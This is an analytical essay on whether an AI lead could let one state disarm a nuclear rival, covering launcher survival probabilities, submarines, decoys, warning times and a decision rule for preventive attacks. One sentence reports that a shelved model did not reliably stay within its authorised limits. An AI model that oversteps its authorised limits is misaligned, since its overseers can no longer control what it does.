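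Geist and his RAND colleague Alvin Moon extended this approach in *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), which, according to Fearon, discusses limits set by computational complexity and the laws of physics. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists similar limits for superintelligence: the physical world runs in real time, moving matter takes time and energy, and every measurement has finite precision. These limits would bind any machine, but they would prevent a disarming strike only if the strike required more than they allow, which depends on the forces involved.

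### How close to perfect the attack has to be

Suppose, as an illustration, that a country has 300 launchers, that an attacker destroys each with probability *p*, and that the outcomes are independent. The chance that none survives is

p³⁰⁰

If an attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each of 300 launchers, the chance that none survives is about 5 percent, and about three survive on average. If the chance per launcher is 99.9 percent, the chance that none survives is about 74 percent. To be 99 percent sure of destroying all 300, the attacker would need a chance of about 99.997 percent per launcher.

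As with the hypothetical Chinese force, failures in a real attack would be linked. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the defender's decoys fool the attacker. The attacker destroys each launcher with a probability of 99.9 percent if the decoys fail and about 91 percent if they work. The overall probability is still 99 percent, so three launchers still survive on average. But the chance that none survives rises from 5 percent to about 67 percent. When the decoys work, about 27 survive.

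Linked failures also make the lack of testing more serious. An attacker can measure how often its missiles miss by firing them at practice targets, but it may be unable to learn how well the enemy's decoys work until war starts.

A cyberattack could affect many launchers at once. If it kept 270 of the 300 from firing for an hour, the first salvo would only have to destroy the other 30. With a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, the attacker would destroy all 30 about 74 percent of the time, the same result as cutting its miss rate against all 300 from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. It would then have an hour to destroy the 270 disabled launchers. If the hack had a 20 percent chance of failing, the figure would drop to about 60 percent, and a failed hack might also warn the defender of the attack.

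### Weapon by weapon

Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology policy official, argue in *Foreign Affairs* that nuclear deterrence will probably survive advances in AI. Their reasons differ by type of weapon.

Submarines seem to be the safest nuclear forces. The ocean covers tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI might combine data from sonar, detectors that sense a steel hull's effect on the Earth's magnetic field, and satellite radar that picks up faint wakes. But underwater drones have limited endurance, and the defender can jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. The attacker also has almost no room for error, because one submarine can carry up to 200 warheads. Winter-Levy cites Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable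 for at least 20 years. A forecast that long depends heavily on how fast AI improves.

Mobile launchers are more exposed. AI is already good at finding patterns in images, and American intelligence agencies probably collect more images than their analysts can examine. China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides images for training an algorithm to recognize them. The defender can respond by hanging netting over roads, moving the launchers faster, or shooting down satellites once a crisis has begun.

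If a country hides its launchers among decoys, an attacker's success depends heavily on the quality of its AI. Suppose 300 real launchers travel among 2,700 fakes, and the attacker wants to fire two warheads at each target. If the attacker can't tell real launchers from fakes, it needs 6,000 warheads. If its AI recognises 90 percent of the fakes, it needs 1,140. But if the same AI mistakes one real launcher in a hundred for a fake, three real launchers on average would not be targeted.

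Missile defence looks the least promising. The defender has less than 30 minutes to track objects moving at about 20 times the speed of sound and tell the warheads from the decoys. AI could help with both tasks, but it would have to learn what decoys look like from the enemy's tests, which the enemy can make misleading. Winter-Levy says that the United States is considering spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. AI could bring that price down, as Pimpale expects, but it would also make the other side's missiles and decoys cheaper.

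Command systems are the hardest to assess. The American system has more than 150 components, including satellites, radars and aircraft, and some countries have bunkers 700 metres underground that could survive a direct hit. AI does not help much against a bunker whose location is already known. Hacking is the more plausible danger, but an intruder would probably need to stay inside the network undetected for a long time, and could test its software only on a copy built from incomplete knowledge of the system. Winter-Levy thinks hacking might at least give an attacker time to hunt for submarines and launchers.

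Stopping a government from giving orders might not prevent retaliation. British submarine commanders carry sealed instructions from the prime minister, which they open if they conclude that the country no longer exists. An attacker that relies on hacking must also consider that its own forces may have been hacked. Fearon suggests that this doubt could slightly favor peace, because it makes any complicated operation look riskier.

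### Whether the defender can keep up

Most of these countermeasures assume that the defender has time to adopt them. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* questions this assumption. It agrees that destroying an entire arsenal in one blow would probably be too uncertain to attempt, but argues that a deterrent only gives a state time to build a better one. It argues that a state without comparable AI can't use that time well enough and eventually falls behind for good.

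The essay supports this with an alternative history in which the United States acquires a fully developed intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, while the Soviet Union still relies on bombers and has no nuclear submarines. The United States would have been strongly tempted to strike, and the Soviet Union would have been strongly tempted to strike first. In reality, each improvement came slowly enough for the other side to respond. AI that automated military research might give one country decades' worth of improvements at once.

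Winter-Levy compares how fast the leader advances with how fast its rival responds. If the leader advances faster, the rival's forces become vulnerable for a while. This can happen even without an intelligence explosion if the rival is slow. For example, Soviet submarines of the 1960s to 1980s were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, and Soviet commanders took years to adapt.

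Whether a rival can respond also depends on the type of advance. It can see and respond to a state filling the ocean with sensors, but there may be no sign when a state only gets better at analysing data it already collects.

Military institutions also cause delays, because armed forces usually take much longer to test and adopt a technology than engineers take to invent it. Pimpale concedes that even an infinitely capable AI would eventually have to wait for people to run its experiments. These delays slow the defender too, but it has less to do. It may need only netting and a few hundred decoy trucks, while the attacker needs a whole system to work on one particular day.

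*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that whether an American lead in AI could disarm a nuclear power depends on the country. China has fewer warheads than Russia, but an American lead would probably not disarm it, because China could use its own AI to improve its forces and protect its leaders from manipulation. Russia has a huge arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI. The smaller nuclear powers are the easiest to disarm because they have fewer weapons, have fewer ways to deliver them and depend more on others.

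The conclusion about China seems reasonable as long as its AI stays fairly close to the American frontier. If China falls several years behind during an intelligence explosion, it would be in roughly Russia's position, but with a smaller arsenal.

The prediction that technology and industrial competition will wear Russia down until it collapses politically, as the Soviet Union did, is less convincing. The United States and South Korea together have an economy about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, as Winter-Levy points out, but they still have little power over what Kim Jong Un does, and his country's poverty has not made his weapons useless. To disarm Russia, the leader in AI would have to turn its wealth into systems that can find and stop Russian weapons, and Russia could make that much harder with old technology.

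Pimpale estimates that an attacker would need two to five years from the time it had a large enough AI lead. In two years a frightened government could build many decoys, change its patrols and perhaps buy better AI from a friendly country. He answers that the attacker's stronger AI would defeat each countermeasure faster than the defender could produce the next. That may be true of software, but it seems less likely for countermeasures that force the attacker to build and deploy more hardware each time.

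### Physics, engineering and speed

Few of the claims in this debate rest on physics. Radar cannot detect a submerged submarine, a missile takes minutes to arrive, and a computer cannot recover information that nobody collected. These facts would constrain even a superintelligence, but they do not rule out a disarming strike. An attacker could detect submarines with enough underwater sensors and shorten missile flight times by basing its missiles closer to their targets.

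Most of the claims are about engineering matters, such as the price of interceptors, the endurance of underwater drones, the quality of decoys and the reliability of an untested plan. Geist's argument about intractability is also partly about engineering, because even if the mathematics shows that an exact answer is out of reach, an approximate one might be good enough for an attacker. AI might change the engineering a great deal, and Fearon's confidence that it won't change enough is a judgement, though a well-supported one.

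Fearon and Pimpale seem to disagree most about whether a defender would respond fast enough. Fearon imagines a defender who sees the danger and responds, as the nuclear powers have done for 80 years, while Pimpale imagines one who responds too late each time. Fearon is probably right if AI progress is gradual or the leader's rival has good AI of its own. If the leader gains a large lead suddenly, the outcome is much less clear, because the history that favours the defender includes no such lead.

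### Partial and imagined threats

AI could make a nuclear force more vulnerable without coming close to disarming it. Winter-Levy describes two views of an attack that destroys 90 percent of an enemy's weapons. The first, more common among academics, is that the remaining 10 percent would do so much damage that destroying the rest hardly matters. The second, which has long influenced American policy, is that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. If American planners hold the second view, Chinese planners have to worry about improvements in American capabilities that fall well short of a perfect disarming strike.

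Fearon doubts that such an improvement would tempt a leader into a premeditated attack. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other will fire first. He also expects the weaker side to take countermeasures, some of them dangerous. Winter-Levy gives the example of launchers that drive faster and so have more accidents. A state that sends fewer radio signals to avoid interception may also find it harder to correct a mistake.

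Mueller and others at RAND have argued that governments may take these steps in response to a capability that doesn't exist. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that nuclear-armed states with less confidence in their ability to retaliate are more likely to adopt AI in ways that make escalation at machine speed possible. Even without AGI, North Korea stated in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangered its command system, as quoted by the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy.

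Better deception would protect nuclear forces but could make them harder to understand. Geist expects AI to have a large effect on deterrence even if the weapons stay safe from attack. His book describes "fog-of-war machines", which, according to Insight Turkey, combine fabricated images, false signals and tricks against radar to exploit an enemy's blind spots. The Modern War Institute imagines underwater drones that change their signatures to imitate a missile submarine. An attacker that can't trust its information about the enemy may decide not to strike. But it may also send more ships and aircraft to check, and the other side could mistake that search for the start of an attack.

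Neither government can easily reassure the other with evidence. If China showed the Americans that its decoys worked, it would help them learn to see through the decoys. The United States could say that it cannot find Chinese submarines, but it would have no good way to prove this.

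## Whether the trailing state would notice in time

Fearon expects a threatened nuclear power to protect its arsenal with decoys and better hiding places, but it can do so only if it notices the threat in time. To launch a preventive attack, the trailing state likewise has to see the lead coming, believe that it matters, and still have time to use force.

Let *T* be the time between the first sign that a foreign government could detect and the point at which an attack would no longer help. The government needs time *d* to detect the sign, *b* to convince its leaders and *a* to prepare an attack. The time left for deciding is

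T − (d + b + a)

If *T* is three years and the three steps take a year, leaders have two years to negotiate, adapt or change their minds. If *T* is nine months, they run out of time before they are ready. The shorter timeline doesn't guarantee peace, because leaders who expect to be late may act before they are fully convinced.

### Slow, fast and hidden approaches

If the United States approaches AGI over ten years and sells each new model to the public, China can copy the models, build more missiles and bargain, and it has no strong reason to attack in any particular month. China also has plenty of time to plan a war, but it would have good information when deciding whether to start one.

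If the lead opens within months and everyone can see it, deliberate preventive war is more likely. Chinese leaders would know that waiting made them weaker, and would have little time to find another response. But they could use only the forces they had ready, and if progress were fast enough, they might not have time to organise an attack.

A trailing state would not attack over a lead it did not know about. If the lead stayed secret, the leading state might gain a decisive advantage without a war, and threats of sabotage would not have deterred it. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be too big to hide. They are probably right that its buildings and electricity use would be, but a rival could watch both for years without learning what the models could do. The rival would also know that a secret lead was possible, and might go to war because it wrongly suspected one.

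### Kreps's case for a faster race

In the Perry World House and RAND collection, Kreps favours speed because she thinks uncertainty about a rival causes more wars than the rival's power does. She starts from the security dilemma, which she takes from the political scientist Robert Jervis. When one state arms for its own safety, others feel less safe and arm too, and the problem is worse when nobody can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. Her example is the early nuclear era, between 1945 and 1962, when the superpowers knew little about each other's capabilities and limits and went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

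Kreps thinks AI makes this worse. Satellites can count missiles, but AI progress sits in datasets, private code and company computers. Companies also have their own timetables, so a foreign government could mistake a commercial decision for a national one. The longer this "pre-AGI zone" lasts, the more chances states have to misjudge each other.

Her argument depends on how much riskier each year of a fast race is, and on how many years of a slow race are dangerous. Suppose a slow race lasts 20 years, with a 5 percent chance each year of a serious misjudgement. The chance of at least one is about 64 percent. A two-year race is safer unless its annual risk is above about 40 percent, eight times as high. This comparison assumes that all 20 years of the slow race are equally dangerous. If only the last three or four are dangerous, most of the benefit of hurrying disappears.

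Kreps also expects AGI to help once it arrives, though that would be after the ambiguous period that worries her most. It could simulate how a blockade or sanctions would play out, and warn leaders how the other side might interpret a move. Rival governments could run separate systems under shared rules about inputs and outputs, so that their forecasts began to agree even if their aims still differed. She concedes that such systems could also spread the same mistake to everyone who trusted them.

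The argument assumes that AGI is 15 to 30 years away and that governments can see a moderate amount of each other's progress through published evaluations, disclosures about models and the scale of computing. Brundage expected that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. On his timetable the race is already fast, but it is unclear whether it will be transparent.

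Competition gives both states reasons to be less open about their progress. Kreps admits that openness is a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that reveals its progress may lose to one that doesn't. She hopes states will open up in small, verifiable steps. The collection's editors ask whether competitive pressure would make shared understanding less likely even after AGI arrives. It seems likely to, because a laboratory's results become more valuable to a thief as the laboratory gets closer to AGI.

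Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* suggests that policymakers would have less reason for secrecy if they concluded that moving first brings only a small military advantage. But they would also have less reason for war, so states would be most open with each other when they least needed to be. Kreps's fast, transparent race looks safe if AGI is mainly a forecasting tool, but less so if leaders expect AGI to decide who rules, because the trailing state could see that it was losing.

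### The observability problem

Mutual assured AI malfunction requires states to recognise a dangerous project before they sabotage it. The AI Frontiers essay on the proposal argues that they often couldn't. Governments would mainly watch computing power, chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient learning from data, which are much harder to see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which it had built for considerably less than leading American models cost. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

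DeepSeek's R1 is good evidence that spies can miss a low-cost technical advance, but weaker evidence that they would miss a decisive lead. R1 brought a follower closer to the leaders. The world found out because DeepSeek published it, and no government had to decide within a week whether to respond by force.

The essay's other objections concern whether analysts could keep up. An intelligence explosion might be over before they understood what was happening. At least a dozen American laboratories develop frontier models, some at several sites. AI-assisted inspections might help, but the tools do not exist yet and may arrive too late. Spying can itself provoke a crisis, because an agent who reports on a rival's progress can also steal its work, and the rival has little reason to assume the agent is only there to observe. A state might also spread false information to make its AI look less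 capable than it is, since rivals are less likely to sabotage an AI that seems harmless.

AI Frontiers describes a spiral under these conditions in which each state expects the other to attack if it suspects a breakthrough, and so considers attacking first. This would be preemptive war in the strict sense, and it could start even if neither state were close to superintelligence.

According to the essay, China can monitor American AI progress more easily than the United States can monitor China's, because Western laboratories are poorly secured and open societies are easier to spy on. American analysts can study the many models that Chinese companies release openly, but have more trouble infiltrating the companies. China's better information helps keep the peace while the United States leads, because the trailing state is the one most likely to panic.

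### Four phases that may not be distinct

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, divides the race into four phases: both states pursue AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it and the other does not, and both have it. While the leader is on the cusp, the trailing state can still try to stop the project. Once the leader has AGI, the trailing state can try to steal or copy it, and Stokes wants the United States to prepare to do so if China gets AGI first.

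Stokes also wants the American government to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China. His options range from diplomacy and espionage to sabotage and, most dangerously, missiles and bombs. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* reasonably asks how anyone would verify that China had AGI. Stokes partly answers this by proposing that agencies decide beforehand what intelligence would justify an attack, and that they track both the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems.

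CNAS warns that the phases may blur together if AGI's emergence is "neither discrete nor observable". The two governments could then disagree about which phase they were in. If an American system did most office work well but could not run a laboratory experiment without help, Washington might think that both countries were still pursuing AGI, while Beijing thought the United States already had it. An American offer to negotiate before anyone won would then seem dishonest to Beijing. A Chinese threat to act "on the cusp" would give Washington no clear warning, because Washington would not know it had reached that point.

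According to *towards mutually assured cooperation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, people will probably recognise decisive AI only in hindsight, which gives rivals a reason to act early. But a gradual advance also lets leaders put off a terrible decision, because no month looks much worse than the one before. Whether China acts early or waits probably depends on how much of the progress it can see. If it can follow each small step, it has no obvious deadline, but if the steps happen in private, it may learn about two years of progress all at once.

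### What outsiders could see in 2026

The physical inputs are the easiest to watch. A Hoover Institution working paper (2026) lists computing power, the most advanced chip factories, lithography machines and electricity among the things a country needs, along with elite engineers, who number only in the hundreds. Brundage thinks companies and countries can already estimate roughly how much computing power others have. They find it harder to tell who controls it, because a company can rent a data centre abroad, and harder still to tell what it is used for, because the same chips can serve chatbot customers or train a successor. Better algorithms also let the same chips do more.

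Outsiders can test released models too, and most estimates of the gap come from these tests. In 2025, Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind. In early September 2026, the research group Epoch AI still estimated the American lead in frontier models at a matter of months. This is consistent with Bessent's talk of a lead of many years, which was about chips, because a country can build good models with worse or fewer chips, or by copying. But the lead in models could widen quickly if research came to depend more on computing power.

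Comparisons of released models also leave out whatever companies have not released. Suppose China's best public model matches an American one from six months ago. If an American company has kept a better model to itself for four months, the real lead may be ten months. If a Chinese company has also held one back for three months, the lead may be seven. Brundage noted in 2025 that competition had shortened the time between building a model and releasing it. That made public models a better guide to private ones, but safety concerns have since given companies a reason to hold models back. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. The next month, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a different unreleased model, so foreign analysts could study the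 proofs without having access to the model.

The speed of research inside a laboratory would be the best sign of an intelligence explosion, but it is harder to see. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervised the work. The share of work that an AI leads also does not measure how much faster the work is going. OpenAI said the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", but it used a different test, so the two claims are hard to compare. Even so, an analyst in Beijing relying on a report from February would have missed nearly all of the change at Anthropic.

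### Years, months or weeks

The evidence suggests that a government would have years of warning of a rival's physical build-up, because it can watch the rival build data centres and power stations long before it knows what they will produce. It would probably also have a year or more of warning before AI produced a disarming force. CNAS argues that AGI does not automatically give a state power, because the state has to apply it to specific tasks at a bearable cost. Most of the weapons in such a force would need factories and tests, though advances in software alone might give no warning.

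A few months seems the best estimate of how much warning the trailing state would get about the models themselves. Spies might lengthen that, and secretive companies might shorten it. In an intelligence explosion, the warning could shrink to weeks because information would go out of date faster. If research ran at ten times its normal pace, a three-month-old report would miss as much progress as used to take two and a half years. Nothing made public by late 2026 shows research moving that fast, though the figures from Anthropic suggest that annual intelligence estimates are already too infrequent.

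A government that wants to stop a rival's AI project has to act on poor evidence, because the clearest signs come after the project has succeeded. A government that only wants to protect its nuclear forces can often wait for better evidence, and buying unneeded decoys does much less harm than launching a mistaken air strike.

### How false alarms could arise

AI Frontiers gives the example of American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when the chips are for a national cloud-computing service. Analysts could make a similar mistake about a shelved model, because a company that withholds a system for safety reasons looks, from abroad, much like one that is hiding a breakthrough.

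Governments may also get bad information from sources in their own country. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which players had to judge whether the technical claims behind a Chinese crash programme were true, while an American company made claims of its own in asking for government support. A company seeking such support has an interest in making the rival look close.

False alarms become more likely as the number of laboratories grows. If each of 12 laboratories has an independent 5 percent chance per year of wrongly appearing to be on the verge of superintelligence, a rival has about a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm every year. Most would probably end when an analyst checked another source. In a fast race there might be no time to check, and asking Washington would not help much, because it would deny having a secret project whether or not it had one.

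## How much risk leaders are assumed to accept

A leader who notices in time that a rival is ahead must still decide whether stopping the rival is worth a risk of nuclear war. Analyses of the AI race differ sharply on what he would choose, but few state how much risk he would accept. A simple decision rule makes their assumptions easier to compare.

### A rule for the trailing leader

The rule adds a separate term for nuclear war to the earlier inequality for preventive attacks. Let *q* be the chance, as the leader sees it, that the rival will gain a decisive advantage if nobody interferes, *s* the chance that an attack would prevent this, and *D* the loss from being dominated. *K* is the cost of the attack, including any conventional retaliation, *r* is the chance of nuclear war that the attack adds, and *N* is the loss from such a war. The leader attacks if

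q × s × D > K + r × N

Suppose two leaders both assign a loss of 100 to nuclear war, 60 to domination and 2 to the attack itself. A sceptical leader who puts *q* at 0.3 and *s* at 0.4 expects an attack to reduce the expected loss from domination by 7.2, so he attacks only if *r* is below 5.2 percent. A leader who puts *q* at 0.8 and *s* at 0.7 expects a reduction of 33.6 and attacks if *r* is below 31.6 percent. Their thresholds differ only because they hold different beliefs about the rival's AI and their own weapons.

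The leader can also choose among attacks. Suppose hacking has a 10 percent chance of preventing the rival's advantage, directly lowers the leader's payoff by 0.2 and adds a 0.2 percent chance of nuclear war. For a missile strike, the figures are 50 percent, 5 and 15 percent. If *q* is 0.3, the net payoff is 1.4 for hacking and −11 for the missile strike. Once *q* passes about 0.82, the missile strike becomes the better choice. A leader might therefore rely on hacking for years and switch to missiles after one alarming report raises *q* past that point, even if his attitude to risk hasn't changed.

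*r* is the chance of nuclear war that attacking adds to the chance from waiting, so it also depends on how dangerous waiting is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect AI-based intelligence to push nuclear powers towards hair-trigger alert and make them take ambiguous warnings seriously. If waiting carries a 2 percent chance of nuclear war and attacking carries 12 percent, *r* is 10 percent. If the race raises these chances to 10 and 15 percent, *r* falls to 5 percent. An attack would then look more acceptable even though it had become more dangerous.

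Fear of nuclear war can restrain an attack, but fear of an AI disaster may do less to restrain the race itself. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the two. In its model of a nuclear standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize for success exceeds

(K + (1 − π)N) / π

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, and *K* and *N* are again the costs of the attack and of nuclear war. With the numbers above, the prize has to be worth more than about 13 if π is 0.9, and more than 104 if π is 0.5. The worse a nuclear war would be, the larger the prize has to be. In the paper's AGI race, by contrast, a state that waits does not make global catastrophe any less likely, so the severity of the catastrophe has no effect on when states deploy AGI. This assumes that one state's restraint does nothing to slow or reassure the other. If leaders believe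 it, the same leader could be reckless about racing and cautious about attacking.

### What the analyses assume

None of the analyses below uses this rule, but each makes or implies assumptions about its terms.

| Analysis | *q*: rival gains decisive advantage | *s*: attack prevents it | *D*: loss from domination | *r*: added chance of nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | High | High enough that data centres need protection (implied) | Very high | High enough to deter an attack, he hopes (implied) |
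| Katzke and Futerman | High, by assumption | High enough to remove the lead | Similar to full nuclear retaliation | Tolerable if the war looks containable |
| Hendrycks and Khoja | High once AI does AI research autonomously | High | High | Low for covert sabotage, higher for open attacks (implied) |
| Delaney | About 70% likely that China will expect it if only the US has superintelligence | About 60% for a delay of at least six months | Communist Party ousted, or China no longer a great power | No estimate |
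| Mazarr | Uncertain, with no obvious threshold | Low without nuclear weapons | Limited if progress is gradual (implied) | High for an attack large enough to work (implied) |
| Burdette and Demelash | Depends on the scenario | Depends on the kind of attack | High if the rival would prey on the weaker state | No separate estimate, but war is unlikely |
| Fearon | Low | No estimate | Limited while the arsenal survives (implied) | Higher when more is at stake |
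| Rendall and colleagues | Leaders may doubt it until an intelligence explosion is evident | Doubtful | High enough that leaders might risk nuclear war | High (implied) |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | High by late 2027 | Doubtful, with many data centres to hit (implied) | Overthrow of the Chinese government | High enough to restrain China (implied) |

No analysis in the table gives a number for *r*, although it is the term that matters most for nuclear war. Most of the disagreement is about *q* and *s*, and a low value of either is enough to prevent a deliberate attack. The leader accepts only a 0.1 percent added chance of nuclear war if *q* is 0.05 and *s* is 0.7, and 0.4 percent if *q* is 0.8 and *s* is 0.05. Leaders could therefore avoid a deliberate attack if Fearon is right to doubt decisive advantage, even if Mazarr is wrong about attacks, and the reverse is also true.

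Mazarr argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The resilience that Frelinger and Mueller recommend would lower *s* further, though a strike might only need to delay the rival by a few months.

Katzke and Futerman make the strongest assumption about *D*. They compare American superintelligence with a full nuclear exchange, which makes *D* roughly equal to *N*. If both are 100, the more convinced leader in the example accepts up to a 54 percent added chance of nuclear war. Yet they also say that the United States would not risk losing one major city to win a war against China. These claims are compatible only if leaders will risk far more to survive than to win. That is plausible, but then China's willingness to attack depends on whether its leaders see second place as a threat to survival.

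Delaney's definition of near-total disempowerment covers both the fall of the Communist Party and the loss of China's status as a great power, which are very different outcomes. Britain, for example, lost much of its power in the twentieth century without a foreign enemy overthrowing its government. A Chinese leader who expects a decline like Britain's and puts *D* at 20 would accept at most a 9.2 percent added chance of nuclear war, even with the higher values of *q* and *s*.

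### Gambling to avoid a loss

Under this rule, a certain loss of 60 is as bad as a 60 percent chance of losing 100, but many people don't see the two as equal. According to prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and will gamble to avoid a loss that otherwise seems certain. In one of their experiments, 92 percent of participants preferred an 80 percent chance of losing 4,000 Israeli pounds to a certain loss of 3,000, even though the gamble's expected loss was larger, at 3,200.

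A leader who thinks domination is certain is in a similar position. If *q* is 1 and *s* is 0.7, the rule allows a 40 percent added chance of nuclear war, and a leader who thinks like most of the participants might accept more. The risk a leader accepts also depends on his reference point. One who is used to being second may not feel he is losing anything. One who expected his country to overtake the United States may feel he is, and an intelligence explosion would give him little time to adjust.

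However, prospect theory doesn't always predict that leaders will be bolder. People dislike losses more than they like equal gains, but domination, the cost of an attack and nuclear war are all losses, so this affects both sides of the inequality. People also tend to give small probabilities too much weight. With the typical values that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, a 5 percent chance of a loss gets a weight of about 11 percent. A leader who thinks domination is merely possible may therefore be more cautious than the rule predicts, because they give too much weight to even a small chance of nuclear war.

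Students in an experiment may behave differently from experienced politicians. Sheffer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Nonrepresentative Representatives* by giving decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The wording of the choices strongly affected how much risk the politicians took. They were also more inclined than ordinary citizens to persist with a failing policy in which they had already invested. These results make it hard to assume that political experience removes such tendencies. But the tasks were hypothetical and the stakes were far lower than in a nuclear crisis, so the results can't be used to determine what *r* a Chinese or American leader would accept.

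### Personal ruin, mistakes and divided governments

A leader may also care more about his own fate than his country's. Fearon compares conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which the side willing to run the higher nuclear risk can beat a stronger opponent. In the rule, a leader's highest bid is the highest *r* he will accept. Fearon suggests that Kim Jong Un plausibly cares more about staying in power than China, South Korea or the United States cares about removing him.

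If domination would mean prison or death for the leader, he might put *D* at 100 even if most citizens would put it at 20. The limit on *r* then rises from 5.2 to 10 percent for the sceptical leader in the first example, and from 31.6 to 54 percent for the convinced one. A nuclear war would probably ruin him too, so he still has no reason to make one certain. But he has more reason to risk one, and an offer that protected his country's economy but not his government would do little to calm him.

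The rule also depends on the leader's beliefs, which may be wrong. Mueller warns that perceptions matter more than real capabilities, which is especially important here because errors in *q* and *s* compound. If a leader overestimates both by half, raising them from 0.3 and 0.4 to 0.45 and 0.6, the limit on *r* rises from 5.2 to 14.2 percent. Mueller attributes major wars in large part to clever leaders who had reasonably good information and still made poor decisions, and he doubts that AI will solve this problem.

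Leaders can be wrong about the other terms for different reasons. Rendall and colleagues note that a state might enter a confrontation unaware that hackers had already compromised its systems, and so overestimate *s*. They also argue that the long absence of nuclear war has led states to act as though deterrence will never fail. Leaders who think this way will underestimate *r*, and may accept a risk they would otherwise reject.

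In a real government, the estimates come from different people. Spies report on the rival's AI, generals judge whether an attack would work, and diplomats predict how the rival would respond. A spy agency may exaggerate *q* because missing a breakthrough would disgrace it, and generals may exaggerate *s* because they want to seem capable. A leader who believes both may attack because of a combination of estimates that no single adviser holds.

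Divisions within a government can also prevent an attack. If the army, the foreign ministry and the party leadership must all agree to a missile strike, the most cautious of them can block it. Covert sabotage needs fewer people's consent, so a divided government may be more likely to sabotage a rival than to bomb it.

### Declining powers

Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist Dale Copeland for the claim that states have started preventive wars because they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage. In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), Copeland argues that most major wars begin when a militarily strong state expects a deep and inevitable decline. If there are several great powers, the declining state has to be much stronger than each of the others before it will risk war, because it may have to fight more than one, but if there are only two, it might attack even when it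 is no stronger than its rival. One of his main examples is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared the growth of Russian power.

A race between the United States and China resembles the more dangerous of these settings, since only two states are seriously competing. But it is not obvious which is the declining power. China has been growing stronger for decades, and would be in decline only if its leaders believed that American AI was about to outweigh those gains. The United States is the stronger military power, and would have the more familiar motive for attacking if it thought China was about to overtake it. This fits Burdette and Demelash's finding that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

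Estimating how often declining powers start major wars requires counting the powers that declined peacefully, not only explaining the wars that happened. The Soviet Union is the most relevant case because it fell behind the United States and collapsed in 1991 without starting a major war, even though it had thousands of nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman quote Amodei's hope that democratic superiority in AI could lead to an "eternal 1991".

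The Soviet case is some evidence that a nuclear power can lose a long competition without attacking. However, the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons still protected it from invasion, so its leaders did not face the disarmament that Aschenbrenner predicts for America's rivals. The collapse also came from within, and a missile strike on the United States would not have prevented it. Chinese leaders may instead conclude that a ruling party can fall even with a working nuclear arsenal. Amodei's phrase could therefore raise *D* in Beijing, although he meant it to be hopeful.

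### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Attacks on nuclear programmes are the closest historical parallel to an attack on a rival's AI project. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* reports that states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons on more than a dozen occasions between 1941 and about 2012. Most of these attacks happened during ongoing wars. In November 1943, for example, Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway and set production back by a few months. Israel's bombings of Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981 and a Syrian reactor in 2007 were not part of a wider war. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran, which also had no nuclear weapons.

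Governments have also seriously considered attacks and then held back. In the early 1960s, President Kennedy's options against China's nuclear programme included tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs. Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but India called it off at the last minute. In the 1994 crisis, according to the American defence secretary William Perry, officials "were prepared to risk a war to stop" North Korea's nuclear programme.

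These cases fit the rule fairly well. Fuhrmann finds that states feel most threatened by a nuclear programme when its owner is authoritarian and has fought them before, and both conditions plausibly raise *q* and *D*. Iraq and Syria each had one facility whose destruction would seriously delay the programme, which made *s* high, whereas Iran had several. The United States held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because it expected *K* to be too high.

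Israel's bombing of the Osiraq reactor also gives some reason to think that a war could start over ostensibly harmless activity, which Rendall and colleagues doubt. France had supplied the reactor exclusively for peaceful purposes, and international inspectors monitored it. A rival might likewise attack a data centre that had civilian customers, if it were sufficiently afraid of the centre's other uses.

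Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, tested the pattern statistically, using all the cases they could identify between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked or seriously considered attacking another's nuclear facilities. They found that attacks were more likely when a state believed the other might use nuclear weapons or otherwise behave aggressively. They found little sign that the prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation deterred attackers.

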